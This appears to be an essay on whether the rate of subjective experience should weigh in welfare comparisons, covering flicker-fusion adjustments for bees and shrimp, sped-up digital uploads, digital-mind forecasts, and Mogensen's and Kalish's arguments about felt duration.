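Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (January 2023) covers 11 farmed species, including bees, and adjusts for the rate of experience. The researchers estimated how intense each animal's pleasures and pains can be, using traits such as learning and emotional behaviour. They then adjusted the results by the species' CFF, discounting the adjustment for the chance that CFF is no guide to the rate of experience. The discount used Schukraft's credences of about 70% that species differ in their rate of experience and about 40% that CFF roughly tracks the difference. Finally, they multiplied by the probability that the animal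 is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything good or bad. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains that the team simulated many possible values for each species because a single number would have hidden the uncertainty in the welfare ranges and probabilities of sentience.

The median estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.071 for bees and 0.056 for salmon. For bees, the 5th and 95th percentiles were 0 and 0.461.

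A simple way to discount for doubt is to average the two possibilities. With a 40% chance that r is the CFF ratio and a 60% chance that r = 1, the multipliers are

honeybee: 0.4 × (200 / 60) + 0.6 × 1 = 1.93

salmon: 0.4 × (72 / 60) + 0.6 × 1 = 1.08

Schukraft got the 40% by multiplying 0.71 by 0.55, so it already includes the 70%. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.7 again would discount twice for the same doubt and lower the honeybee's multiplier to 1.65.

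These multipliers may explain why Rethink Priorities estimates a larger welfare range for bees than for salmon. Readers found this result hard to accept, and Rethink Priorities also finds it implausible. It let the result stand because the two ranges overlap a great deal, because people may be biased towards vertebrates, and because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to change the scores. But if it adjusted for CFF in roughly the way above, dividing out the multipliers gives 0.037 for bees and 0.052 for salmon. Any credence in CFF above about 20% would then be enough to put bees ahead. The adjustment uses a credence that Schukraft limited to mammals and birds.

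Including the rate also makes the estimates easy to misuse. Rethink Priorities describes a welfare range as a comparison of how intense animals' experiences can be at a given time, which excludes the rate. With the CFF adjustment, the number is better understood as welfare per hour of clock time. The bee's 0.071 can therefore be multiplied by clock hours, but first converting those hours into subjective hours at r = 2 or r = 10 counts the rate twice.

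The project that produced the estimates ended in February 2023, and the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* followed. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer describes the book's moral weights as adjustments to the estimated impact of helping animals, so that it can be compared with the impact of helping people. Users therefore have to check which adjustments a given weight already includes.

Another approach is to measure time in pain and postpone the comparison between species. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* estimates that the average farmed shrimp spends 157 hours (90% interval: 28 to 356) in pain equivalent to "disabling" pain, one of the Welfare Footprint Project's intensity categories. With about 608 billion shrimp dying on farms each year, this comes to 95 trillion hours.

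A charity needs r to compare helping shrimp with helping people or chickens, but not to choose between two ways of helping shrimp, because r would multiply both sides equally. A deep-sea shrimp has a CFF of about 24 Hz. If farmed shrimp had the same CFF and their rate of experience were proportional to it, the 157 hours would count as 63 human hours. But Schukraft's general range for r, 0.1 to 10, would give anywhere from 16 to 1,570 human hours. That is a hundredfold range, whereas the uncertainty about the hours themselves is only about thirteenfold.

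## The sped-up upload: moral weight per hour of clock time

Nobody knows a shrimp's rate of experience, r, to within a factor of a hundred. With an upload, an engineer would choose the speed factor and could look it up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses the case of a sped-up upload to ask whether a mind's own time or clock time should count when the two differ.

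### A mug that takes six minutes to fall

They imagine engineers who slice and scan a brain, combine the resulting map with a theory of how each kind of neuron and synapse works, and run the result on a computer. The upload lives in a virtual world or watches ours through a camera. Suppose it is conscious and runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. If somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before the mug lands.

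One second of clock time gives the upload 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A mug that slips off a table 75 cm high lands after 0.39 seconds, which is six and a half minutes for the upload. The mug drops less than 2 cm in the first of those minutes, so at first it would seem almost to hang in the air.

The upload's flicker limit also depends on its camera. An ordinary camera takes 60 pictures a second, so the upload would see each picture for 17 of its own seconds. Such a camera can't register a flicker faster than 30 Hz, so dividing the upload's flicker limit by the human 60 Hz would give an estimate for r of 0.5 instead of 1,000.

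Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a brain could in principle compute a million times faster than ours, since the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about half a millionth of the speed of light. The table converts clock time at both speeds.

| Clock time | At a factor of 1,000 | At a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
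| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of it, and they doubt that cocaine gives its users more subjective time. They think the drug probably makes the brain jump between thoughts more quickly, with less time for each, while the brain's basic computations run at the usual speed. By that standard, racing thoughts in a skidding car would not lengthen a person's subjective time either.

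They then formulate a "principle of subjective rate of time", which they say they do not argue for. It covers only cases "where the duration of an experience is of basic normative significance", and in those cases "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

Because of this condition, the principle settles only which duration to use if duration matters, not whether it matters in a given case. The word "basic" also excludes cases in which time matters for the sake of something else. For example, a surgeon who has six hours to save a leg must go by clock time, however fast her patient thinks. Nothing in the principle implies that pain lasting twice as long is twice as bad, which the pain formula assumes.

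### From the same computation to more welfare per hour

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closer to giving a reason. They propose, tentatively, that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. One can turn this into an argument about welfare:

1. A program goes through the same states in the same order whether it runs at a factor of 1 or 1,000.
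2. If experience depends only on the computation, both runs produce the same experiences in the same order.
3. The same experiences contain the same total of pleasure and pain.
4. The fast run takes a thousandth of the clock time, so it contains a thousand times as much welfare per clock hour.

The program goes through the same states at any speed only if the upload is sealed off from our world. An upload that talks to people waits 17 subjective minutes for a reply that takes them a second, and it may get bored or lonely. A slow copy in the same conversation would have different experiences.

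Philosophers dispute the claim that experience depends only on the computation, but many people who work on the subject find something like it plausible. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it was that some brain simulation could in principle have experiences, and the median answer was 88%. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue will reject this step of the argument.

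The argument depends mostly on the inference from the same experiences to the same total of pleasure and pain. Two glasses of the same wine can taste alike though one holds more. Similarly, two headaches could be alike in everything the sufferer could notice and differ in amount because one lasts an hour by the clock and the other 3.6 seconds. Somebody who measures pain by clock time can accept that the two runs feel the same from the inside and still hold that the slow one contains a thousand times as much pain. Bostrom and Shulman rule this out by including quantity in their proposition, so an opponent will want a reason to accept it. Mogensen rejects the inference, for reasons described in the next section.

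The best reason to weigh an upload's experiences by subjective time is that weighing them by clock time has implausible results. Suppose an engineer moves an upload with an hour-long headache to a computer that runs it at a thousandth of normal speed. The headache now lasts about 42 days, but the upload has no thought, reaction or desire in that time that it would not have had in an hour at normal speed. If clock time is the measure, the engineer has made the headache a thousand times worse, and moving the upload to a faster computer would make it less bad. A defender of clock time might reply that our intuitions about such machines are weak evidence.

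Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two separate runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. On their view, the amount of experience therefore depends on the computation done. Fast and slow runs of the same program count equally, and clock speed affects only how long each run takes.

### A forum discussion of clock speed

Brian Tomasik (2011), who writes about suffering in animals and computer programs, raised the issue in *Sentience and clock speed*, on an online forum for utilitarians. He quoted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's questions and asked whether the speed of emotion also varies between species. The discussion continued until 2013.

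One participant, Pablo Stafforini, argued that for a hedonistic utilitarian only the computation matters. A faster computer runs the same program, so the total pain stays the same and only the pain per hour of clock time changes. Tomasik agreed, writing that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. This sameness argument leaves open which steps to count, which becomes a practical problem with the simulated fly brain.

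Another participant, DanielLC, argued from relativity that an AI might run faster than a human in one frame of reference and slower in another. If pain were measured in objective time, the total would then depend on the observer, whereas a total measured in subjective time would be the same for everyone. Tomasik thought relativity was a separate issue, but he agreed that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it.

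The relativity argument defeats only a crude version of the clock-time view. All observers agree on the reading of a clock that travels with the subject, so a defender of objective duration can use that clock. Observers also have nothing to disagree about when the upload and the clock are on the same desk.

DanielLC also thought that if running more computations in sequence adds welfare, running more in parallel should too, so a brain with twice as many neurons should produce twice as much. Tomasik replied that extra neurons count only if they add to the awareness of feelings as good or bad, which he presumed takes up a small part of the brain. By the same reasoning, speeding up only an upload's vision would add nothing to its welfare.

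For animals, Tomasik first considered heart rate, as von Baer had. A cat weighs about 100 times as much as a mouse, and its heart beats about a third as fast. Tomasik guessed that heart rate is not the same as the speed of experience, but thought the pattern should slightly raise our estimates of that speed for small mammals.

In 2013 Tomasik added average neuron firing rates, which Jan Karbowski had calculated from how much glucose each species' brain uses. They were 6.18 Hz for a mouse, 5.03 for a rat, 4.47 for a cat and 1.68 for a human. If welfare were proportional to these rates, a mouse would count 3.7 times as much per hour as a human, and a rat 3.0 times. Using flicker thresholds instead, a brown rat would count 0.65 times as much as a human. Tomasik doubted that firing rate was a good proxy and pointed out that the figures came from a theory, not recordings. He concluded that if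 species differ by so little, clock speed may not deserve a high priority in calculations about animals. That reasoning doesn't apply to uploads, whose speeds could differ by factors of thousands.

### How bad is an hour of harm?

Even if a sped-up mind has more experience per clock hour, harming it for an hour may not be worse. And even if the harm is worse, the mind may not deserve more money or votes. Each of these claims needs its own support.

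The harm done by speeding up an upload depends partly on whether the program or something outside it determines when the pain stops. Suppose a sealed simulation includes an hour-long headache. At a factor of 1,000 the headache is over in 3.6 seconds of clock time, and by the sameness argument it is exactly as bad as at normal speed, so the engineer who speeds up the program does no harm. Now suppose a fault causes the upload pain until an engineer repairs it, which takes her an hour. At normal speed the upload suffers for an hour, but at a factor of 1,000 it suffers for about 42 subjective days.

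Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI than a human. Suppose an upload and a human are in equally intense pain, and one technician needs ten minutes to help each of them. If she helps the human first, the upload suffers for an extra 10,000 minutes of its own time, about a week, whereas the human suffers for an extra ten minutes if she helps the upload first. On their principle she should start with the upload unless the human's pain is about a thousand times as intense. But she could also slow the upload to normal speed while it waits, which would cut its extra pain to ten minutes, or pause it, which would prevent the extra pain entirely if a paused mind feels nothing.

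Their other question is whether an upload sentenced to four years in prison should serve four calendar years, which at a speed-up of 1,000 would be 4,000 subjective years, or four subjective years, which would be over in 35 hours. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed using such a speed-up to make punishments longer. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arithmetic, a mind running a million times faster than normal would serve a thousand-year sentence in about eight and a half hours.

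The principle helps with only part of this, because prison sentences serve several purposes. If the purpose is to make the offender suffer in proportion to the crime, the duration of the experience matters in itself, and under the principle the judge should count subjective years. A thousand years of imprisonment would then be a monstrous punishment even if it took only eight and a half hours of clock time. If the purpose is to protect the public, clock time matters, and eight and a half hours of imprisonment would protect people only briefly. Some of the prisoner's losses also depend on subjective time and others on clock time. A human prisoner who serves four calendar years misses much of his child's growing up, while an upload that serves four subjective years in 35 hours comes home to a child less than two days older.

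A court sentencing a sped-up upload to four years would have to specify both a subjective length and a calendar length, and could set each for a different purpose. Human law has never had to do this because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, subjective time hardly varies among biological humans.

### Money, hardware and votes

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Subjective speed is one of nine ways they list for a digital mind to become one; others include cheap copying, a low cost of living and more intense pleasure. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, because chips are so much faster than neurons. The comparison is rough, since a chip may need many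 cycles to imitate one neuron.

They hold that if a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, subjective time seems to be the right measure of how much it gains from living longer. They cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who propose the principle without arguing for it, so its support comes mainly from its own plausibility.

How much moral weight speed adds per unit of resources depends on how much hardware it requires. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do most of the work and run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom report his estimate that doubling an emulation's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed.

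Suppose an emulation at normal speed costs a dollar an hour to run. At Hanson's prices, a thousand dollars then buys an hour of one emulation at 1,000 times normal speed, or an hour of a thousand emulations at normal speed. Both give 1,000 subjective hours, so speeding up an emulation produces no more experience per dollar than copying it. Near the limits of the technology, each further increase in speed would cost more, and slower copies would produce more experience per dollar.

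But the thousand copies are arguably new individuals, whereas the fast emulation is one existing individual who gets a thousand times as much life. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating new happy people. On that view, the speed-up gives us a reason to spend the money, but making the copies may not. Shulman and Bostrom say that speed is especially relevant for this reason. Speed also lets a rich emulation buy itself centuries of subjective life, whereas a rich human can buy at most some extra years.

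Moral views differ on whether the fast mind should get the money. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would have to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful to them. Someone who believes in property rights would refuse the transfer. Someone who believes in equal shares would give the upload the same income as anyone else and let it decide whether to spend it on speed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They estimate that a utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and that humans would find it at least 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

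None of this requires the upload to have a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom point out that unequal treatment of two beings with equal status can be justified when they have different interests at stake. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to a younger patient because she has more life to gain. A fast upload might likewise have more to gain. Speed would make it a super-beneficiary but not a "super-patient", their term for a being whose interests count for more even when they are no stronger than ours.

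Votes are even less closely connected to speed. Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds could outvote humans, but only because there could be so many of them. They suggest that a person who copies himself might have to share his vote with the copies, but they don't propose extra votes for minds that run faster. Somebody who sleeps six hours a night has 20% more waking experience than somebody who sleeps nine, and both get one vote. A vote gives a person a say in decisions that affect her, and it isn't obvious why that say should grow with the number of hours she lives through.

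A fast upload might have a better complaint about how often elections are held. If elections are four calendar years apart, it lives for 4,000 subjective years under a government it can't remove. More frequent elections, at least for laws that apply only to fast minds, would meet that complaint without giving anyone a second vote.

### Speed in forecasts of digital minds

Forecasts of how many digital minds there will be also have to account for speed. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked experts to imagine that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were 1 year for a thousand humans, 2 years for a million, 5 for a billion and 10 for a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the average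 for a trillion to nearly 500 years, excluding those who answered "never".

Caviola and Saad defined capacity for welfare as the capacity to be benefited or harmed in ways that matter morally, but they did not specify how fast the digital minds would run. Some respondents considered speed anyway. They raised the possibility that a digital mind might have far more experience than a person in the same clock hour, and the point that this would make no difference if welfare depends on objective duration.

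Respondents also noticed that the question might concern capacity at a moment or capacity added up over time. A pain in a fast mind need be no more intense at any instant than the same pain in a slow one, so both minds would have the same capacity at that instant. Over a calendar year, the fast mind would have a thousand times as much, if subjective time counts. A median of ten years could therefore mean quite different things to different experts.

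The survey also covered super-beneficiaries, defined as minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Most experts doubted that these would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. But any mind with human-like feelings and a speed factor above 1,000 would qualify if capacity is measured per calendar year and welfare is counted in subjective time. The doubters may expect digital minds to run more slowly than that, or they may think that speed doesn't count, and their answers don't show which.

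Measuring computing power instead of counting minds avoids part of the problem. One consideration in the survey was based on the assumption that a digital mind needs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly as many as a human brain, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷. The same hardware could run a billion minds a thousand times faster. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, the amount of experience per clock hour would be the same, even with a thousandth as many minds.

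Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts individuals instead, and takes no position on whether they are conscious. He defines a digital mind by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. Considering each possible use in turn, he gives median estimates of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. His upper estimate for 2050, based on the 97.5th percentile for each use, is 91 billion.

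Shiller takes speed into account when he weights these numbers. He multiplies the number of minds of each kind by their hours of activity per year and by a mindedness score of up to 1, which reflects how strongly they show the traits. The table shows the result for a single mind in four of the roles.

| Role | Assumed activity | Hours a year | Mindedness | Weight of one mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
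| Virtual friend | 6 hours a week | 312 | 0.87 | 270 |
| Robot pet | 3 hours a day | 1,095 | 0.87 | 950 |
| Virtual employee | 24 subjective hours a day | 8,760 | 0.36 | 3,150 |
| Virtual researcher | 10 subjective years a year | 87,600 | 0.36 | 31,500 |

Shiller assumes that only the virtual researcher runs faster than a human. He sees no obvious reason for a virtual friend to have much more subjective time in a conversation than the person it is talking to, and he assumes that a robot pet computes at the pace of its owner's world. A researcher doesn't have to keep pace with anybody, so he assumes it runs 10 times as fast as a human. One virtual researcher therefore has about as much moral weight as 116 virtual friends, although the friends score higher on mindedness.

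Virtual friends and robot pets dominate the weighted total in his median projections. Researchers, employees and simulated people dominate it in his mean projections, because unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers raise the mean. If we counted researchers' clock hours instead, each researcher would weigh the same as an employee. If researchers ran at Bostrom and Yudkowsky's factor of 1,000, each would weigh as much as about 11,600 virtual friends.

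## Simone's simulated lives: the case against felt duration

Shiller's weights for virtual researchers and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle are both based on the idea that a mind's welfare should be measured in its own subjective time. Mogensen thinks many people believe this because of a thought experiment about simulated minds, which he describes in order to argue against it.

Tiny probes inside a woman called Simone record everything her nervous system does, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. Engineers then build a simulation from the recordings and run it several times. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that the simulation is conscious, so each run produces a new person who has exactly Simone's experiences. Some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades. If Simone lived for 80 years, a one-hour run has a speed factor of about 700,000, and a toothache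 that lasted ten minutes in her life lasts less than a millisecond in the run.

Many people find it obvious that the speed makes no difference to how good or bad these lives are from the inside. Mogensen restates the thought as an argument with two premises:

1. The part of lifetime welfare that depends only on what a person experiences is the same for Simone and all her copies.
2. The best explanation is that pains and pleasures count by their felt duration, which is the same in every run, and not by clock time, which varies.

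He is willing to grant the second premise if the first is true, but he denies that anyone has given a good reason to believe the first. He separately argues that understanding what felt duration is shows that it doesn't matter.

Mogensen claims only that feeling longer does not make a pain worse if its intensity, clock duration and everything else that matters are the same. He doesn't argue that clock time is the right measure, though he finds that view more plausible than it first appears. In the 2023 working paper, he gives some credence to a third view, that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally and something else makes long pains worse.

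### If felt duration is the speed of thought

People feel sure that felt duration matters but can't say what it is. Mogensen therefore looks for a theory of what felt duration is and asks whether the thing it identifies matters. If it clearly doesn't, the original conviction was probably a reaction to a vague idea.

Arstila and Phillips theorize that time seems to slow in accidents because a person's thoughts speed up relative to the events she perceives. Suppose two people have an equally intense toothache for ten minutes, and one is thinking about a chess problem twice as fast as usual. Her toothache doesn't seem worse merely because she considered more moves. If the extra thoughts distracted or frightened her, that would presumably change the pain's intensity, which the pain formula counts separately.

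One could object that almost anything sounds unimportant when a theory reduces it to something else. For example, pain is bad, but the firing of certain nerve fibres doesn't sound bad. Mogensen replies that only about half of philosophers think pain is just events in the nervous system, and that those who do must explain why we should trust how pain feels over how it looks to a neuroscientist. They might say that introspection has a special authority, but that wouldn't help defend the importance of felt duration, because the theory already describes it from the inside, in terms of conscious thoughts and perceptions.

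The theory also lacks a unit for the amount of thinking. Human minds may be similar enough to compare roughly, but Mogensen says comparing very different minds is like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. If felt duration determined how bad pain is, we might be unable to compare the welfare of different species at all.

Schukraft defends felt duration by analogy with intensity. If two people get the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, what matters is how much it hurts, not the voltage, and he sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen responds in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (2024), a summary of his paper for an online forum. He compares the voltage to how long a hand touches a hot stove, and the pain to how long the burning sensation lasts. He argues that we should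 care about the sensation, but that we can time it with a clock. This seems right, and it means the analogy favors neither felt duration nor clock time.

### If felt duration is a number of frames

According to the other theory, Merino-Rajme's, an event feels longer if it contains more frames of experience. Someone who accepts this might think that nothing more needs explaining, since pain is made of frames and more frames means more pain.

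Mogensen objects that continuous experience seems possible, even if human experience is in fact discrete. Each way of counting a continuous mind's frames has absurd results:

- If there is no number of frames, we can't say that an hour of its pain is worse than a minute.
- If there are uncountably many, one second of its pain contains more frames than any human life, and as many as eight hours of its own pain.
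- If there is one frame for each unbroken stretch of consciousness, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second, provided it is unconscious before and after.

He concludes that the frame can't be the basic unit of how much pain there is. A defender of the frame view could deny that continuous pain is possible. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2016) holds that any pleasure or pain that lasts must consist of a finite number of pieces, each of which may be instantaneous or may last for some time but have no parts. But that claim is about every possible mind, so experiments on human vision can't establish it.

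### Finer detail in a throbbing pain

Mogensen then considers two reasons why the number of frames might matter. The first starts from the view, held by the philosophers Jamie Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka, that doubling a pain's intensity more than doubles its badness.

Suppose a pain spends half its time at intensity 2 and half at intensity 6, and its badness per second is the square of its intensity. A mind with short frames feels both levels, while a mind with long frames feels only the average, which is 4:

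short frames: (2² + 6²) / 2 = 20

long frames: 4² = 16

The pain is 25% worse for the mind with short frames. But a steady pain at intensity 4 has a badness of 16 for both minds, so this isn't a general reason to count frames. Once frames are short enough to separate the two levels, making them a million times shorter doesn't make the pain any worse. With this squared measure, a pain that spends equal time at two levels can be at most twice as bad for the mind with shorter frames, and it is twice as bad only if the lower level is zero.

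The calculation also assumes that blurring produces an average, which Mogensen calls pure conjecture. If the mind with long frames felt the peak of 6 throughout, its pain would have a badness of 36, and finer resolution would make the pain less bad.

### Gaps between percepts

Mogensen also suggests that consciousness is intermittent. Each percept, or brief conscious experience, might last x milliseconds and be followed by a gap of y milliseconds with no experience. If a faster frame rate shortens the gaps but not the percepts, pain fills more of each minute, which is surely worse.

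People might not notice the gaps. An experience of a round red patch is not itself round or red, so an experience of unbroken pain might not be unbroken. Each percept could represent the state of an injured hand over the last fraction of a second, and successive percepts could represent overlapping stretches of time, so the pain would seem continuous.

The effect has a limit. Normally pain fills x / (x + y) of the time, and it can't fill more than all of it, so the largest possible multiplier is

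(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

Nobody knows the real values. In the table, each percept and its gap add up to 450 milliseconds, the longest window in the line-offset experiment.

| Percept (x) | Gap (y) | Share of time filled with experience | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 50 ms | 89% | 1.1 |
| 225 ms | 225 ms | 50% | 2 |
| 50 ms | 400 ms | 11% | 9 |
| 1 ms | 449 ms | 0.2% | 450 |
| 0.00045 ms | almost 450 ms | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

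Below the limit, the multiplier equals the increase in the frame rate. A rate 2.4 times the human one would make pain 2.4 times as bad only if human percepts filled at most 42% of waking life. For r = 10, the top of Schukraft's range for bees, they could fill at most 10%. A millionfold multiplier would require human percepts to last less than half a microsecond, about two thousand times shorter than a nerve impulse. Somebody who was awake for 53 of her 80 years would then have been conscious for 28 minutes in total.

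The explanation also requires percepts to stay the same length when the rate rises, and Mogensen knows of no reason to think they do. In Simone's case they presumably don't, because a program that runs a thousand times faster shortens percepts and gaps alike. Experience then fills the same share of each second, and the multiplier is 1. The explanation therefore fails in the case where people feel most strongly that speed matters.

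Even where the explanation works, it doesn't support felt duration. The pain is worse because it fills more clock time, and people had overestimated how much of an ordinary minute the pain filled.

### Matching one life to another

One argument for the first premise about Simone is that her copies can't tell their lives apart, and that indistinguishable experiences must be equally good or bad.

Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences that take time to be indistinguishable. Someone at the end of six minutes of pain can't distinguish her situation from that of someone who has had one minute of pain and falsely remembers five more. But six minutes of pain are worse, and during the first five minutes either person could easily tell which experience she was having. The experiences must therefore be compared moment by moment, which requires a rule for matching the moments.

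Matching the copies by clock time makes them easy to distinguish. Half an hour after the start, the copy whose life takes an hour is 40 years old, while a copy running at normal speed is still a newborn. Matching them by age makes them indistinguishable, but it assumes that subjective time is the right way to line up two lives. Mogensen admits that the clock rule makes the same kind of assumption about clock time.

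A more neutral proposal is that two experiences are indistinguishable if at least one way of matching their moments leaves the subject unable to tell any matched pair apart. He refutes it with a very simple mind, whose memory reaches back only a few milliseconds. It feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In a second case, it feels the same pain for two seconds. The function

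f(t) = 2t

matches each moment of the short pain to one of the long pain, so that 0.25 seconds goes with 0.5 and 0.9 goes with 1.8. At every matched pair, the mind feels the same pain and remembers the same few milliseconds. The pains are indistinguishable by the proposed test, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

One reader objected that the numbers from 0 to 1 can also be matched one to one with the numbers from 0 to 2, even though the second range is twice as long. Mogensen replied that his test is stricter, because the subject must also be unable to tell the matched moments apart.

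The example refutes the test, but a defender of subjective time can accept the example because it doesn't specify how fast the two minds run. If they run at the same speed, the two-second mind goes through twice as many brain states, and the defender can agree that its pain is worse. If the two-second mind is the one-second mind run at half speed, she will deny that its pain is worse, as she does for Simone. She then needs a different argument for the first premise, and the obvious one is that the same process happens in every run.

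### Turing machines and identical brains

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a set of rules for moving from one configuration to the next. The model doesn't specify how long the machine spends in each configuration. If the mind is this kind of computation, one might conclude that the time it takes can't affect how good or bad its experiences are.

Mogensen thinks this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind object that it leaves out timing, although thinking happens in real time. Its defenders respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. The lack of a tempo marking in a musical score doesn't mean that tempo makes no difference to the performance. A defender of subjective time could answer that tempo matters to listeners because their own pace stays the same,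 whereas Simone speeds up along with the music.

A commenter on the working paper made the argument without computers, by comparing two brains that go through the same physical events, except that in one of them signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between nerve impulses are half as long. The commenter thought that, on any plausible theory, both brains would have the same total pleasure and pain. This claim covers only how experiences feel. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, such as marriage or children, thinking twice as fast doesn't necessarily make those wants more important.

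Mogensen replied that any description that lists a brain's states in order without timing them is incomplete, whether or not it describes a computation. He added that he was only trying to show that one argument for the two brains' equal welfare is bad, not that their welfare differs. But the commenter was judging the two brains directly, not inferring anything from a model, so pointing out what models omit doesn't answer the judgement. Mogensen can still say that he doesn't share the judgement, or that it comes from the same vague idea of felt duration that he has already given reasons to distrust.

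### Waiting between steps, and moments without length

Another reader pointed out that a higher clock speed shortens the wait between a processor's steps but doesn't make signals cross the chip faster. Suppose that at each step the signals take 1 nanosecond and the chip then waits for 9. When the program runs ten times slower, the signals still take 1 nanosecond, but the wait grows to 99. If the mind feels nothing during the waits, its pain takes up the same amount of wall-clock time in both runs.

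A believer in clock time can accept this reply, which would imply that Simone's lives are equally good without appealing to felt duration. The reply undermines Mogensen's second premise as well as his doubts about the first.

Whether a headache lasts longer in a slow simulation depends on what a mind feels while the chip holds its state. If somebody pauses the program for a year in the middle of a headache, few people would say the headache lasted a year. But a slow run is a run with many short pauses, so anyone who thinks the slow headache is worse has to explain why short pauses prolong it and a long one doesn't. Perhaps an experience takes many steps to produce, so that short waits are part of it and long ones interrupt it, but then waits must stop counting at some length. The comparison with pauses doesn't extend to the two brains, where the signals themselves are slower.

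Michael St. Jules, who also commented on Mogensen's summary, questioned the limit of 1 + y/x, which assumes that percepts have some length. If they were instantaneous, we would have to count them instead of adding up their durations, and twice as many percepts would mean twice as much pain, with no upper limit. Clock time would also give the wrong answer for such a mind, because its percepts would have a total duration of zero and its pain would count for nothing.

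Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would need to think about it more. He compared it to puzzles about events that have zero probability but could still happen. The objection is a problem for believers in clock time if instantaneous percepts are possible, but there is little reason to think brains have them. As St. Jules pointed out, a nerve impulse takes time, and there may be no single instant at which a neuron fires.

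### Kalish and the arcade

Devin Kalish's master's thesis in bioethics, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, is partly a reply to Mogensen. Kalish starts with a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. If only clock time counts, your life contained no more joy or suffering than any other few minutes with the same average feeling. Kalish can't accept this, or the further implication that half a second of agony that feels like a million years is better than one ordinary second of the same agony.

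Kalish rejects the frame theory because, if frames sped up while the rest of the mind didn't, a person could finish experiencing a conversation before it took place. Frame rate can therefore track subjective time only if it changes with the speed of mental processing. Kalish concludes that the theory based on thought is correct and tries to show that the speed of thought matters after all.

Speeding up most of a person's thoughts would only make her mind race. But if somebody sped them up one kind at a time, at some point the world would start to look slow. Kalish suggests that the thoughts sped up at that point are not thoughts that she has but thoughts that she is. What matters, on this view, is not how much pain the universe contains but how much pain happens to how much of a subject:

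welfare = ∫ E(t) × T′(t) dt

E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is how fast the subject's stream of thought is running. If a copy of Simone runs at 1,000 times normal speed and has a pain of intensity 5, then 3.6 seconds give 5 × 1,000 × 3.6 = 18,000, the same as an hour of that pain at normal speed. This is the pain formula with T′ in place of r, so Kalish's contribution is the justification for it.

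When Kalish raised this, Mogensen replied that we may be our feelings rather than our thoughts. A creature that has feelings but no thoughts seems to matter, while a thinking machine that feels nothing does not seem to. If Simone is her feelings, we have no special reason to measure her experience by the speed of her thoughts.

Kalish takes this seriously and offers a second argument, about how we measure amounts. Suppose a brain uses 1,000 molecules of a hormone in 10 seconds, with 100 in use at any moment. At half speed it uses the same 1,000 in 20 seconds, still with 100 in use at any moment. Counting the molecules in use every second and adding up the counts would give 1,000 at full speed and 2,000 at half speed, though the brain used the same amount both times. Kalish thinks that adding up pain over clock time makes the same mistake.

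This would be convincing if pain were something the brain uses up, like a hormone. If pain is a level, like a temperature, the snapshots are the right method, since two days of fever are more fever than one. Kalish concedes that a level of happiness seems different from an amount of consciousness, and lists mental states that stay the same for different lengths of time as a possible counterexample. If a mind's pain never changes, it is unclear what would be flowing.

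### Lee's matching pains

Lee agrees with Mogensen that a pain has no felt length that could make it worse, but the argument also raises a problem for clock time. It concerns two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event is to Slowly what a two-second event is to Quickly, and both perceive the world accurately. Slowly's experience may therefore seem to have a greater felt length.

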